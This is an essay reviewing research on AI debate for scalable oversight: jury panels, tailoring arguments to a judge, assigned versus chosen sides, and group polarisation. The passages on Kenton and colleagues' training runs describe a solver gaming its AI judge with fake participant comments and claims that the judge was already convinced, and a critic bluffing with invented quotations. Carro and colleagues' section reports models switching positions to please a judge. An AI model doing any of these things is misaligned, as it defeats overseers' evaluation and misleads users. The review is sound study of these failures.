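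Even so, 2.8% of 1,000 claims is 28, and a debater needs only one. Whether the jury makes the debate safer depends on how well the debater can search. A debater that picks claims roughly at random will fail far more often than before, but one that knows the judges thoroughly may go straight to one of the 28. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that a jury holds up against the worst claims a debater could reach. Carro and colleagues assigned fixed statements to their debaters, so they acknowledge that their results concern the average case.

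They also list four questions about jury design that Voudouris and colleagues leave open: how well judges' confidence tracks their accuracy, how much diversity a jury needs, whether its members should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should serve together.

The jury proposal is meant to produce correct verdicts, and its effect on which arguments debaters make is less certain. A trick that works only on judges with one viewpoint cannot win over a panel where those judges are a minority. The debater then needs either a different trick for the other judges or an argument that persuades judges with several viewpoints. Sound arguments may do this better than unsound ones. But nearly everyone makes some of the same mistakes, and a debater facing a very mixed panel might learn to rely on those.

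Adding an opponent can give some of the same protection without changing the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained against an AI judge learned to fool the judge, and that adding a debate opponent reduced this. In one test, they weakened the judge so that it could not solve the mathematics problems on its own. When the solver faced no critic, it learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced. With a critique and then a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did with a critique alone. But its verdicts still became less reliable during training, about as fast as the ordinary judge's.

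This is evidence that more debate can partly make up for a judge's lack of ability, but not that it can persuade a capable but stubborn judge.

### Judges with the wrong standards

When debaters have to win over judges with other viewpoints, some of the arguments those judges reward may be useless to the people who need the answer.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, offered prizes for essays that might inform its thinking about AI, and chose the judges from within the foundation. A critic said that social scientists increasingly see diverse perspectives as essential for reaching the truth, and that like-minded groups are prone to groupthink and extremism. On this view, a contest with such judges would mostly confirm what the foundation already believed.

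Someone else replied that these were good reasons to hire people with a broad range of views and to invite essays from a broad range of writers, but not to change the judges. They argued that if the foundation put a social conservative on the panel, and an essay won by appealing to her with arguments the foundation found unconvincing, the foundation would have learned nothing. They added that the foundation was the best judge of what it had found informative.

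The critic answered that the arguments the foundation finds compelling are not necessarily compelling. Judges from inside the foundation were the right choice if the contest was meant to find arguments that the foundation finds compelling, but not if it was meant to find arguments that are compelling. Asked to describe a better procedure, the critic suggested that a foundation would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own people on such a panel. The rest would mostly be leading scientists, academics and professionals with expertise in the subject, perhaps with a few generalists.

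The reply about the social conservative identifies a real drawback, and the worked example shows its size. If the person who needs the answer is type A, a debater under unanimity uses two of its four slots for points this person considers worthless, so they hear a1 and a2 but probably not a3. Whether this is a loss depends on whether they are right to give the b points no weight. If parents do misread excited children, the type A reader has been missing something they would never have learned from a panel they chose themselves.

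The critic's suggested panel avoids much of the difficulty because its members differ in what they know rather than in their standards of evidence. A child psychologist and a statistician may disagree about sugar, but either can usually explain to the other why a point matters. A judge who relies on horoscopes would also make the panel more diverse, but would give debaters a reason to discuss horoscopes.

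Organisers could also split the judge's two jobs, so that people with other viewpoints question the debaters and the person who needs the answer gives the verdict. The questioners would raise more points, and nobody would have to reward an argument they thought worthless. But the debaters would still have little reason to volunteer arguments that the person giving the verdict was likely to dismiss, so those arguments would come up only if a questioner thought to ask.

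The foundation at least knew whose beliefs it was trying to inform. An AI company that uses debate to train a model for the public has no single person whose standards could settle which arguments are worthless. If all its judges come from its own staff, the model learns to persuade people like them.

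## Do AI debaters fit their arguments to the judge?

A debater might learn about its judge from a description, from the judge's questions and comments, or from verdicts during training. Experiments have tested whether debaters then adapt, but most measured verdicts or changes of opinion and did not compare the arguments.

The clearest sign that changing the judge changes the arguments comes from training on mathematics problems, where the judges differed in ability rather than viewpoint.

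### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who hold strong beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Participants then judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking airborne particles.

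OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. In a debate, two copies argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false", and the judge could question either of them. Each consultant argued for an answer picked at random. Both debaters and consultants could cite web pages from a collection that deliberately included misinformation, but the judges could not read those pages. After removing poor-quality sessions, Rahman and colleagues had 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the debates and consultancies.

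| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The 15.2-point improvement that Rahman and colleagues highlight for mainstream judges is debate's lead over consultancy (71.1% against 55.9%). These judges gained only 6.9 points over their starting accuracy, and about half of the lead exists because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptical judges, debate's lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

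Consultancy lowered accuracy most when mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. These judges kept the right answer in only 39.5% of 76 sessions, while sceptical judges in the same position kept it in 60.9% of theirs. But Rahman and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge's beliefs. Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, although they remained overconfident.

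The comparison may favour debate. After the consultancies, the organisers chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. These judges were only slightly more accurate at the outset, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

The experiment is also a weaker test of stubborn beliefs than its topic suggests. The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, and some of the claims had little to do with what divided them. For example, someone who distrusts vaccines has no particular reason to care whether ferrets spread the virus differently from humans, which was one of the claims.

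Rahman and colleagues had two AI models rate the transcripts for the debaters' use of persuasion strategies, and the results were similar for both groups of judges. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in 67% of cases with either group. They encouraged critical thinking in 25% of cases with sceptics and 28% with mainstream judges, and offered alternative explanations in 23% and 27%, respectively. They rarely told stories or tried to build rapport.

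Nobody had told the debaters what the judges believed, so this similarity is weak evidence about whether debaters would tailor their arguments if they could. The categories are also broad. In the sugar debate, citing the trials and pointing out that parties excite children even without cake could both count as conflicting evidence, although they might persuade different people.

### Telling the debaters what the judge believes

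A second study by Rahman and colleagues addresses the question more directly. They replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o, each given the persona of one of the participants. A persona included the person's age, politics and religion, along with their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In one condition, the debaters also received the persona and an instruction to use it to their advantage. In the other, they received neither.

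The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they did not. If each condition had roughly as many debates as the human study, this 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Both figures are higher than the 69.8% for GPT-4o judging without a persona, but the persona may not be the reason, because the judges with personas also had more detailed instructions on checking evidence.

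The debaters may have changed their arguments even though accuracy stayed similar, because both knew the persona and could use it. If the two sides in the sugar debate learned that the judge was a parent, they might both stop citing the trials and argue about birthday parties instead. The transcript would be completely different, but the honest debater might be just as likely to win.

Rahman and colleagues did not compare the arguments in the two conditions. Anyone comparing them from the transcripts would have to be careful, because the published instructions differ in more than the persona. Debaters who knew the persona also faced stricter rules on evidence, with deductions for repeating an argument or citing the same evidence in each round. Those rules alone could lead debaters to raise new points.

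The paper prints two debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona. In one, they faced a sceptic and argued about whether the virus is genetically unlike coronaviruses found in pangolins. Sceptics in this study believed that the virus was man-made, but neither debater appealed to this belief or avoided contradicting it. One said that the virus had split off from bat viruses decades ago, and the other said that it probably came from a mixing of bat and pangolin viruses. In the other debate, before a mainstream judge, the debaters argued about whether pro-vaccine groups on Facebook are smaller than anti-vaccine ones, and spent most of their time on whether influence counts as size. Neither debate shows obvious tailoring to the judge, but two examples cannot show how common tailoring was.

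These AI judges may also be poor stand-ins for people. After debates, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human judges' 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them, so the personas did not make it judge more like the people it was imitating. Rahman and colleagues suggest a follow-up study in which debaters know the beliefs of human judges.

### AI persuasion tailored to a person's views

AI persuasion researchers have tested more directly how much knowing the listener helps. In their experiments, one AI model usually talks to one person with no opponent, so the setup resembles consultancy more than debate.

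Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. Some models received the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. The researchers trained others using this information and details such as age and party.

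Personalisation increased the effect on opinions by 0.43 points on average across all methods, and no single method added more than one point. Models simply asked to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34 points, and telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Asking models to recast arguments in terms of the listener's moral values, known as moral reframing, shifted opinions less than simply asking them to be persuasive.

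When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A debater rewarded for winning might therefore gain more by adding facts, true or false, than by studying the judge. But the conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and most debaters have a strict word limit. A debater with 100 words has to choose which facts to include, and knowing the judge could help more with that choice than it did in the longer conversations, though the experiments didn't test this.

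Other studies of tailoring have conflicting results. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters in one experiment when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to, but large studies found that tailoring had little benefit over a good general prompt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes conflicting results; one study found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

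The kind of information about the judge may explain some of this. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to someone's demographics or opinions should not help if these don't matter to that person. A judge's income would probably be useless in the sugar debate, but it might be very useful to know that the judge has run a dozen children's parties.

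A wrong guess about the listener can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second study, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. The paper suggests that people find a message less relevant when it seems to address someone else.

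This matters for panels because all the judges read the same transcript, so an argument tailored to one judge may seem misdirected to the others. A debater facing a diverse panel might therefore use general arguments that put nobody off, instead of including something for each viewpoint. The panel would then see fewer of the arguments that only some people find persuasive, although its organisers wanted it to see more.

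### Whether tailoring changes content or only tone

A debater could tailor its case to a parent by making the same argument in a warmer tone or by using a different argument. Only using a different argument affects argument coverage, and the persuasion experiments rarely separate the two. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work on psychological profiles in which researchers matched the language or the content of messages to each profile. Hackenburg and colleagues report how much personalisation changed people's opinions, and they count claims to measure how much information a conversation contained. Neither measure shows whether people with different views heard different arguments.

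*Sensed but Not Told* mentions experiments on charitable giving that varied how emotional an AI model's language was and its apparent personality. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change whether they donated. If judges respond the same way, a debater that changes only its tone may be more likeable without winning more often.

AI models sometimes change the substance of what they say to suit a person, even when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested this by replacing politically contested terms in a question without changing its substance. The new wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 4.2% for closed ones. When users stated their political ideology, models also moved towards their position.

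Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that debaters who may choose a side tend to take the one the judge's persona favours. A debater with an assigned side could adapt to the judge only by changing which arguments it uses for that side.

### Reading the judge during the debate

Debaters can also learn about a judge during a debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge commented after each round and stated how likely each answer was to be correct, and the debaters could see both. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team, and they argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read.

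Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each wrong verdict. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. For example, a judge might have guessed early on that a character was lying, and the debater might then have chosen quotations that supported this suspicion. The same thing happened in 24% of the consultancies that judges got wrong.

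These percentages represent only a few cases. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people, so 29% of the mistakes is about seven debates. The consultancy figure is about six of 96 sessions. Playing to a false intuition contributed to an error in about 5% of all debates and 6% of all consultancies, so having an opponent did not clearly prevent it. A mistake could have several causes, and this was rarely the only possible one. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

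The tally covers only wrong verdicts, so it does not show how often honest debaters noticed a judge's doubts and answered them. It is also weak evidence about viewpoints, because in 91% of the debates judges started out giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They had no settled beliefs about the stories for a debater to exploit, and the false intuitions were probably hunches formed during the debate. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate with judges who already hold strong views.

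Michael and colleagues also point out that debaters sometimes need to know about the judge. When a question is ambiguous, the right answer can depend on the user's situation and reasons for asking. A parent who asks whether sugar makes children hyperactive may really want to know whether to serve cake just before bedtime, which would make evidence about sleep relevant. They suggest that debaters might need to gather such information before committing to an answer. They warn that this would give debaters a new opportunity to manipulate the judge, who could be talked into a framing of the question that works against the judge's interests.

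### Learning from one judge's verdicts

Kenton and colleagues (2026) kept the same AI judge throughout training, so their solver and critic had many chances to learn what it would accept.

In training without a critic, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained text disguised as comments from another participant by the 30% mark, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The solver also began writing in an authoritative tone and declaring problems flawed. The judge's evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

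When a critic argued against it, the solver did not develop most of these habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts. The critic added only about two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more in practice, because nobody could tell when to stop training on questions without known answers.

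The critic adapted to the judge as well. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording in the problem, which sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

Kenton and colleagues tried instructing the critic either to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way with both sets of instructions. If rewards favour tailoring arguments to a judge's beliefs, an instruction to ignore those beliefs would probably lose its effect during training too.

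The critic argued differently before the weakened judge, which had its step-by-step reasoning switched off and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. It mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. Pointing out a skipped step presumably works only if the judge can follow the mathematics well enough to see that the omission matters.

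This is close to a direct test of whether the judge affects which arguments debaters make, because the critic started from the same model in both cases and only the judge differed. The evidence is still limited, because Kenton and colleagues base these descriptions on a partly automated reading of the transcripts and do not count how often each kind of objection appeared. The two judges also differed only in ability, not in beliefs.

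Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the verdicts more than the arguments. With the weakened judge, the critic kept bluffing, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. But the judge focused more on the mathematical details, which may be why the reply restored most of the accuracy lost by weakening the judge. Early runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from a reply, since its verdicts had stayed accurate without one.

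Kenton and colleagues also found that it is hard to learn how to persuade a judge of the truth. They trained the critic separately with access to the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too erratic to learn from. A debater may therefore recognise the right answer but fail to find an argument that its judge will accept. These were mathematics problems, where a sound argument can in principle be checked line by line. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible or flattering arguments.

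## Does it matter who is assigned to argue which side?

A debater allowed to choose its side can defend whichever answer the judge already favours. If both debaters did this, nobody would defend the other answer, and the judge would miss all the arguments for it, not just one or two.

Assigning the sides prevents this. It also suits experimenters, who often need someone to defend a wrong answer so they can test whether a judge recognises it. The drawback is that a debater may have to argue for something it does not believe. In theory, a reward for winning can be enough to make it build a good case, but listeners may not respond to that case as they would to a sincere one.

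### Paying people to take sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an economic reason for assigning sides. In their model, a decision-maker needs others to look for evidence but cannot see how hard they look, and can reward them only based on the final decision.

Suppose a council owns an empty plot. Evidence of heavy traffic would favour building a road, and evidence that local children have nowhere to play would favour a playground. If the council sees evidence for both or for neither, it leaves the plot alone. Looking for either kind of evidence takes $100 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time.

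The council could hire one neutral investigator and pay him a bonus if it builds something. If he looks only into traffic, he has a 40% chance of earning the bonus. Looking into playgrounds as well raises this to only 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the council builds nothing if he finds both kinds of evidence. The extra 8 percentage points are worth another $100 of effort to him only if the bonus is at least $1,250, so the council would pay $600 on average for $200 worth of work.

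The council could instead hire two partisans, paying one only if it builds the road and the other only if it builds the playground. If both look, each earns the bonus 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). The bonus must be about $417 to make looking worth $100 of effort, so the council pays $200 on average.

If each search succeeded 60% of the time, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to do both. One search would earn him the bonus 60% of the time, while doing both would earn it only 48% of the time. Paying him when the plot stays empty wouldn't help, since he could earn that money by doing nothing.

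The result depends on the council being unable to pay for the evidence itself. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, relaxes this restriction by letting pay depend on the information people provide, and still finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents.

The partisans in this model don't need to believe in their causes, because the reward is enough to make them search for evidence. Che and Kartik's adviser, by contrast, searches because he expects the evidence to prove him right. Debate training also usually rewards debaters only for the verdict, so the model is encouraging for assigning debaters their sides. But it assumes that someone who looks for evidence can present it as well as anyone else.

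### Law students who bought facts

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested whether partisans search harder. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked his friend to the floor and thrown something at him, and the friend had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The legal question was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

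The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case. Each fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed the points they kept would earn them money. The researchers told half of the students to serve a client and made part of their pay depend on a verdict in the client's favour. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also told each student whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. The researchers controlled how many of the purchased facts favoured the student's side.

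The table shows the average number of facts bought when both lawyers had the same role.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Partisan against partisan | Neutral with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the facts were against them. Partisans in this position bought 26 facts on average, and neutral lawyers bought about 20. These averages include students whose opponent had the other role. The differences in the other two rows could be due to chance.

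The students then decided what to pass on to the judge. Partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues paired the students to see what a judge would have heard from both lawyers together. When the facts were split 25–75, two neutral lawyers presented them in that proportion, but two partisans presented them at about 36–64.

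Lind and colleagues point out that this can correct for bad luck when the first facts lawyers find don't represent the whole case. But if those facts are representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger side. When only one of the two lawyers was partisan, the mix of facts always shifted in that lawyer's favour, for example from 50% to 60%. A debate could similarly tilt toward one side if that side must argue its position while the other may be candid.

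The researchers also counted how many different facts each pair presented, a rough measure of argument coverage. Two partisans presented 18 or 19 facts and two neutral lawyers about 20, a difference that could be due to chance, so partisans did not present more facts overall.

The numbers in the table may explain this. With a 25–75 split, the partisan on the weaker side bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable. The partisan on the stronger side bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each had presented only the favourable ones, the judge would have heard about 20 facts, with 35% supporting the weaker side. This is close to what Lind and colleagues observed. The extra searching added a few facts for the weaker side, but the partisans left out most of what they had found.

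Unlike AI debaters, these students could not reply to each other. They also chose from facts the researchers had written, so the experiment could not show whether partisans think of arguments that nobody else would.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

From 1587 to 1983, the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, recounts this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in Spirituality & Health. She also describes two experiments that tested whether an appointed critic has the same effect as a sincere one.

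In the first, participants sat at separate computers and discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each saw messages that seemed to come from the other three group members, but the experimenters had written them all in advance. The participants all favoured low compensation. In some groups, one of the supposed members argued for a high award. Participants heard either that this was her own opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, but her arguments were the same in both cases.

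Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter generally wrote down more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups discussed a management problem with either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one kind agreed with what she was arguing and that another disagreed with it, but they did not know what the third thought. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocates again followed the same script. When asked afterward for as many solutions as possible, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who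 had faced a devil's advocate. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ in their effect, so even an advocate known to believe her own arguments did not have the same effect as someone who dissented without being asked.

Nemeth suggests that people treat someone who is playing a role differently, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

Because the arguments were the same in every condition, these experiments cannot show whether sincere people argue better. They measured what listeners thought of afterwards, which is more relevant to the points judges raise themselves. A judge who knows the organisers assigned the sides might ask fewer questions or contribute less to deliberation. Organisers could test this by showing two groups of judges the same transcript and telling only one group that the debaters had chosen their sides.

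AI debaters also differ from these devil's advocates because they have something to gain from winning. Nemeth mentions that Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recommend red teaming, in which teams try to defeat each other, as a stronger alternative to the devil's advocate. She doubts that it can replace sincere disagreement, but neither of her experiments tested red teaming.

McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) state in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, and they have developed a questionnaire to measure who tends to take on the role. Their claim is compatible with Nemeth's results if an appointed critic is less useful than a sincere one but better than none.

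The kind of assigned dissent may matter too. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy, in which someone attacks a proposal, with dialectical inquiry, which also requires a counterproposal. Among 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, those with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to produce them. A debate in which each side defends its own answer resembles dialectical inquiry, and one in which a critic attacks a single answer is more like devil's advocacy.

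A sincere argument can also be separated from the person who holds it. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes an AI system that presents a minority member's opinion to the group as if it were the system's own, which protects that person from social pressure. If Nemeth is right, the group might think less hard about an opinion it hears from a machine with an assigned role. But the group would hear an argument that the person might otherwise have kept to themselves.

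### What AI models believe and which side they choose

An AI debater can also argue against its own view, if it has one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro and colleagues (2025) investigated how this affects debates. They used questions with no agreed answer, so their experiment did not measure whether judges were right.

The researchers started with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their work for mass destruction and has to decide whether to continue. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any where a model's answer changed, leaving 145.

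They also measured consistency by asking each question six times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here, p is the share of answers in each of three categories: the two positions and a refusal to choose. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that gives a different answer once in six attempts scores 0.45. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021, so the models rarely changed their answers. But a model may repeat an answer without having anything that deserves to be called a belief, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their method is relatively weak.

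Next, they told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described the judge's persona, and asked it to choose a side to defend. They wrote the personas to conflict with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty before revenge faced a vindictive judge who leaned towards vigilante justice.

All four models often switched from their own position to the one the judge would presumably prefer, but they rarely did so when they had no information about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

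This is direct evidence that a judge's viewpoint can change what an AI debater argues for. Both sides were still defended in this experiment because the researchers gave the remaining side to the opponent. One side could go undefended under the original 2018 rules, which let both debaters choose the same answer. Suppose that in 90% of debates, each debater picks the side that a like-minded panel favours. If they choose independently, both will pick it in 81% of debates. Two copies of one model would probably make the same choice even more often.

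### Arguing for and against a belief

In the debates themselves, each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. In one format, the debaters wrote their statements simultaneously, and every model argued both sides of each question. The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other:

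chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating 2 − rating 1) / 400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. These ratings give o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and o3 won 80% of their debates.

Carro and colleagues also gave each model separate ratings for arguing for and against its beliefs. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. In the other format, where the debaters took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when both argued for what they believed. Its overall rating was about 100 points lower than o3's because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. In consultancy, too, models won more often when they argued for their beliefs, whether they had chosen the side or the researchers had assigned it.

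Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may already have shared the debaters' beliefs. For example, one question was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. If the debaters and the judge all think this is wrong, whichever debater argues against it will probably win. That debater is also arguing for what it believes, but its belief need not have made its arguments any better.

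On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of simultaneous debates, whichever models were arguing, and in 77.7% of consultancies. This consistency suggests that its prior beliefs may have influenced the verdicts, and Carro and colleagues infer that they played a substantial role. A better test of whether the assignment matters would compare two debaters arguing for the same side of a question, only one of whom believes that side is right. This would require questions on which the models disagree.

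The quality ratings showed the opposite pattern. The researchers asked GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief on the same question. It tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Debaters also tended to attack their opponent more in these arguments.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-chat may have had its own opinions. But if it shared the debaters' beliefs, it should have been less likely to prefer arguments against those beliefs.

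Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort than telling the truth and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that a debater needs more evidence to defend the harder side. The law students with unfavourable facts also worked harder, even though the researchers had assigned their roles at random.

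An assigned debater might therefore write better arguments for an unpopular answer and still lose. This would be a disadvantage if the organisers care only about the verdict, but not necessarily if they want to know what people can say for each side. The quality ratings do not show whether the debaters raised a greater variety of arguments, because GPT-5-chat compared the arguments two at a time.

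### The advantage of speaking second

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker could respond to everything the first had said, and nobody could answer its final statement. In five of the six model pairings, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance. Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge.

The researchers' procedure suggests another possible cause. The first speaker chose its side, often to suit the judge's persona, and the second speaker had to take the other side. But the researchers never gave the judge this persona, and instead told it to be objective. If the first speaker gave up its own view to please a vindictive judge, the second speaker got to argue for that view, which the actual judge may well have preferred too.

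The researchers repeated each debate with the other model choosing its position and speaking first. If both models chose the position that suited the persona, the second speaker defended the opposing position both times, so the repeat does not separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of position. Some of the apparent advantage of speaking second could therefore come from first speakers doing worse because they chose a position to please a judge who did not exist.

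Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between debates where the debaters made their statements simultaneously and debates where they took turns. But they measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and a bias towards the second speaker might not change the average if that speaker is equally likely to be right or wrong. To guard against this bias, organisers could have the debaters write simultaneously, or keep the sides fixed and run each debate again in the opposite order.

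### When a debater defends its own answer

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also examined open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it considers correct and its opponent has to defend the other. They asked the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to answer each question directly, then checked how the copy assigned to that answer had done in existing debates, so no debater actually chose its side. They analysed open consultancy in the same way.

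The model's own answer was correct for 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of other text questions, and 71% of questions that included images. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at noticing when it was wrong, but somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right.

These two effects can cancel out. A judge who always accepts an answer that is right 84% of the time is also right 84% of the time. If an opponent persuades the judge to reject 5% of the correct answers, accuracy falls by 4.2 percentage points, and the judge must catch about 26% of the wrong answers to make up for it (0.16 × 0.26 ≈ 0.042). In practice, judges were no more accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still consider open debate safer for training, because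 consultancy is more likely to reward a model for its mistakes.

These results also show that an assigned opponent can be useful even if it does not believe what it is arguing. Whenever the model's own answer was wrong, the copy defending the correct answer was arguing against the answer it would have given. It still helped judges notice the mistake more often than they did in consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that future experiments should let both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic was free to agree with the solver, but it learned not to because only votes against the solution earned it a reward. Assigning a side may be unnecessary if the rewards give a debater enough reason to disagree.

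If debaters choose their own sides, the reward for agreeing would partly determine whether an answer goes undefended. Suppose two debaters who choose the same answer each get half the full reward, while debaters who disagree divide it according to the judges' votes. If one judge in three can be persuaded to vote for the unpopular answer, defending it earns a third of the reward, so a debater does better by agreeing with its opponent. If agreeing earns each debater only a quarter, one of them has a reason to defend the unpopular answer. But if the judges are like-minded and none can be persuaded, defending it earns nothing, and the organisers would have to assign someone to do it.

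## Do like-minded groups of people miss arguments?

Debate researchers have rarely counted the arguments in their transcripts, but psychologists who study juries and committees have done something similar. They give a group a case to discuss, record the conversation and check which facts came up. Because they know all the facts available to the group, they can also see which ones it left out.

Members of these groups have to come up with the arguments as well as decide, and nobody is rewarded for arguing the other side. They are more like judges deliberating than like debaters. In an AI debate, a debater might still raise a fact that such a group would leave out, if it helped that debater win.

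### How discussion can make a group more extreme

Like-minded people often hold stronger views after talking to each other. Brauer et al. (1995) describe two classic examples. In one, French students who already liked Charles de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after a discussion. In the other, people talked with others who had similar racial attitudes, and the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups grew.

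The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained this with persuasive arguments theory. They proposed that people base their opinions on the arguments they know for and against something, and that discussion introduces them to new ones. In a like-minded group, most of these are likely to favour the side everyone already leans towards, so hearing them pushes the group further that way.

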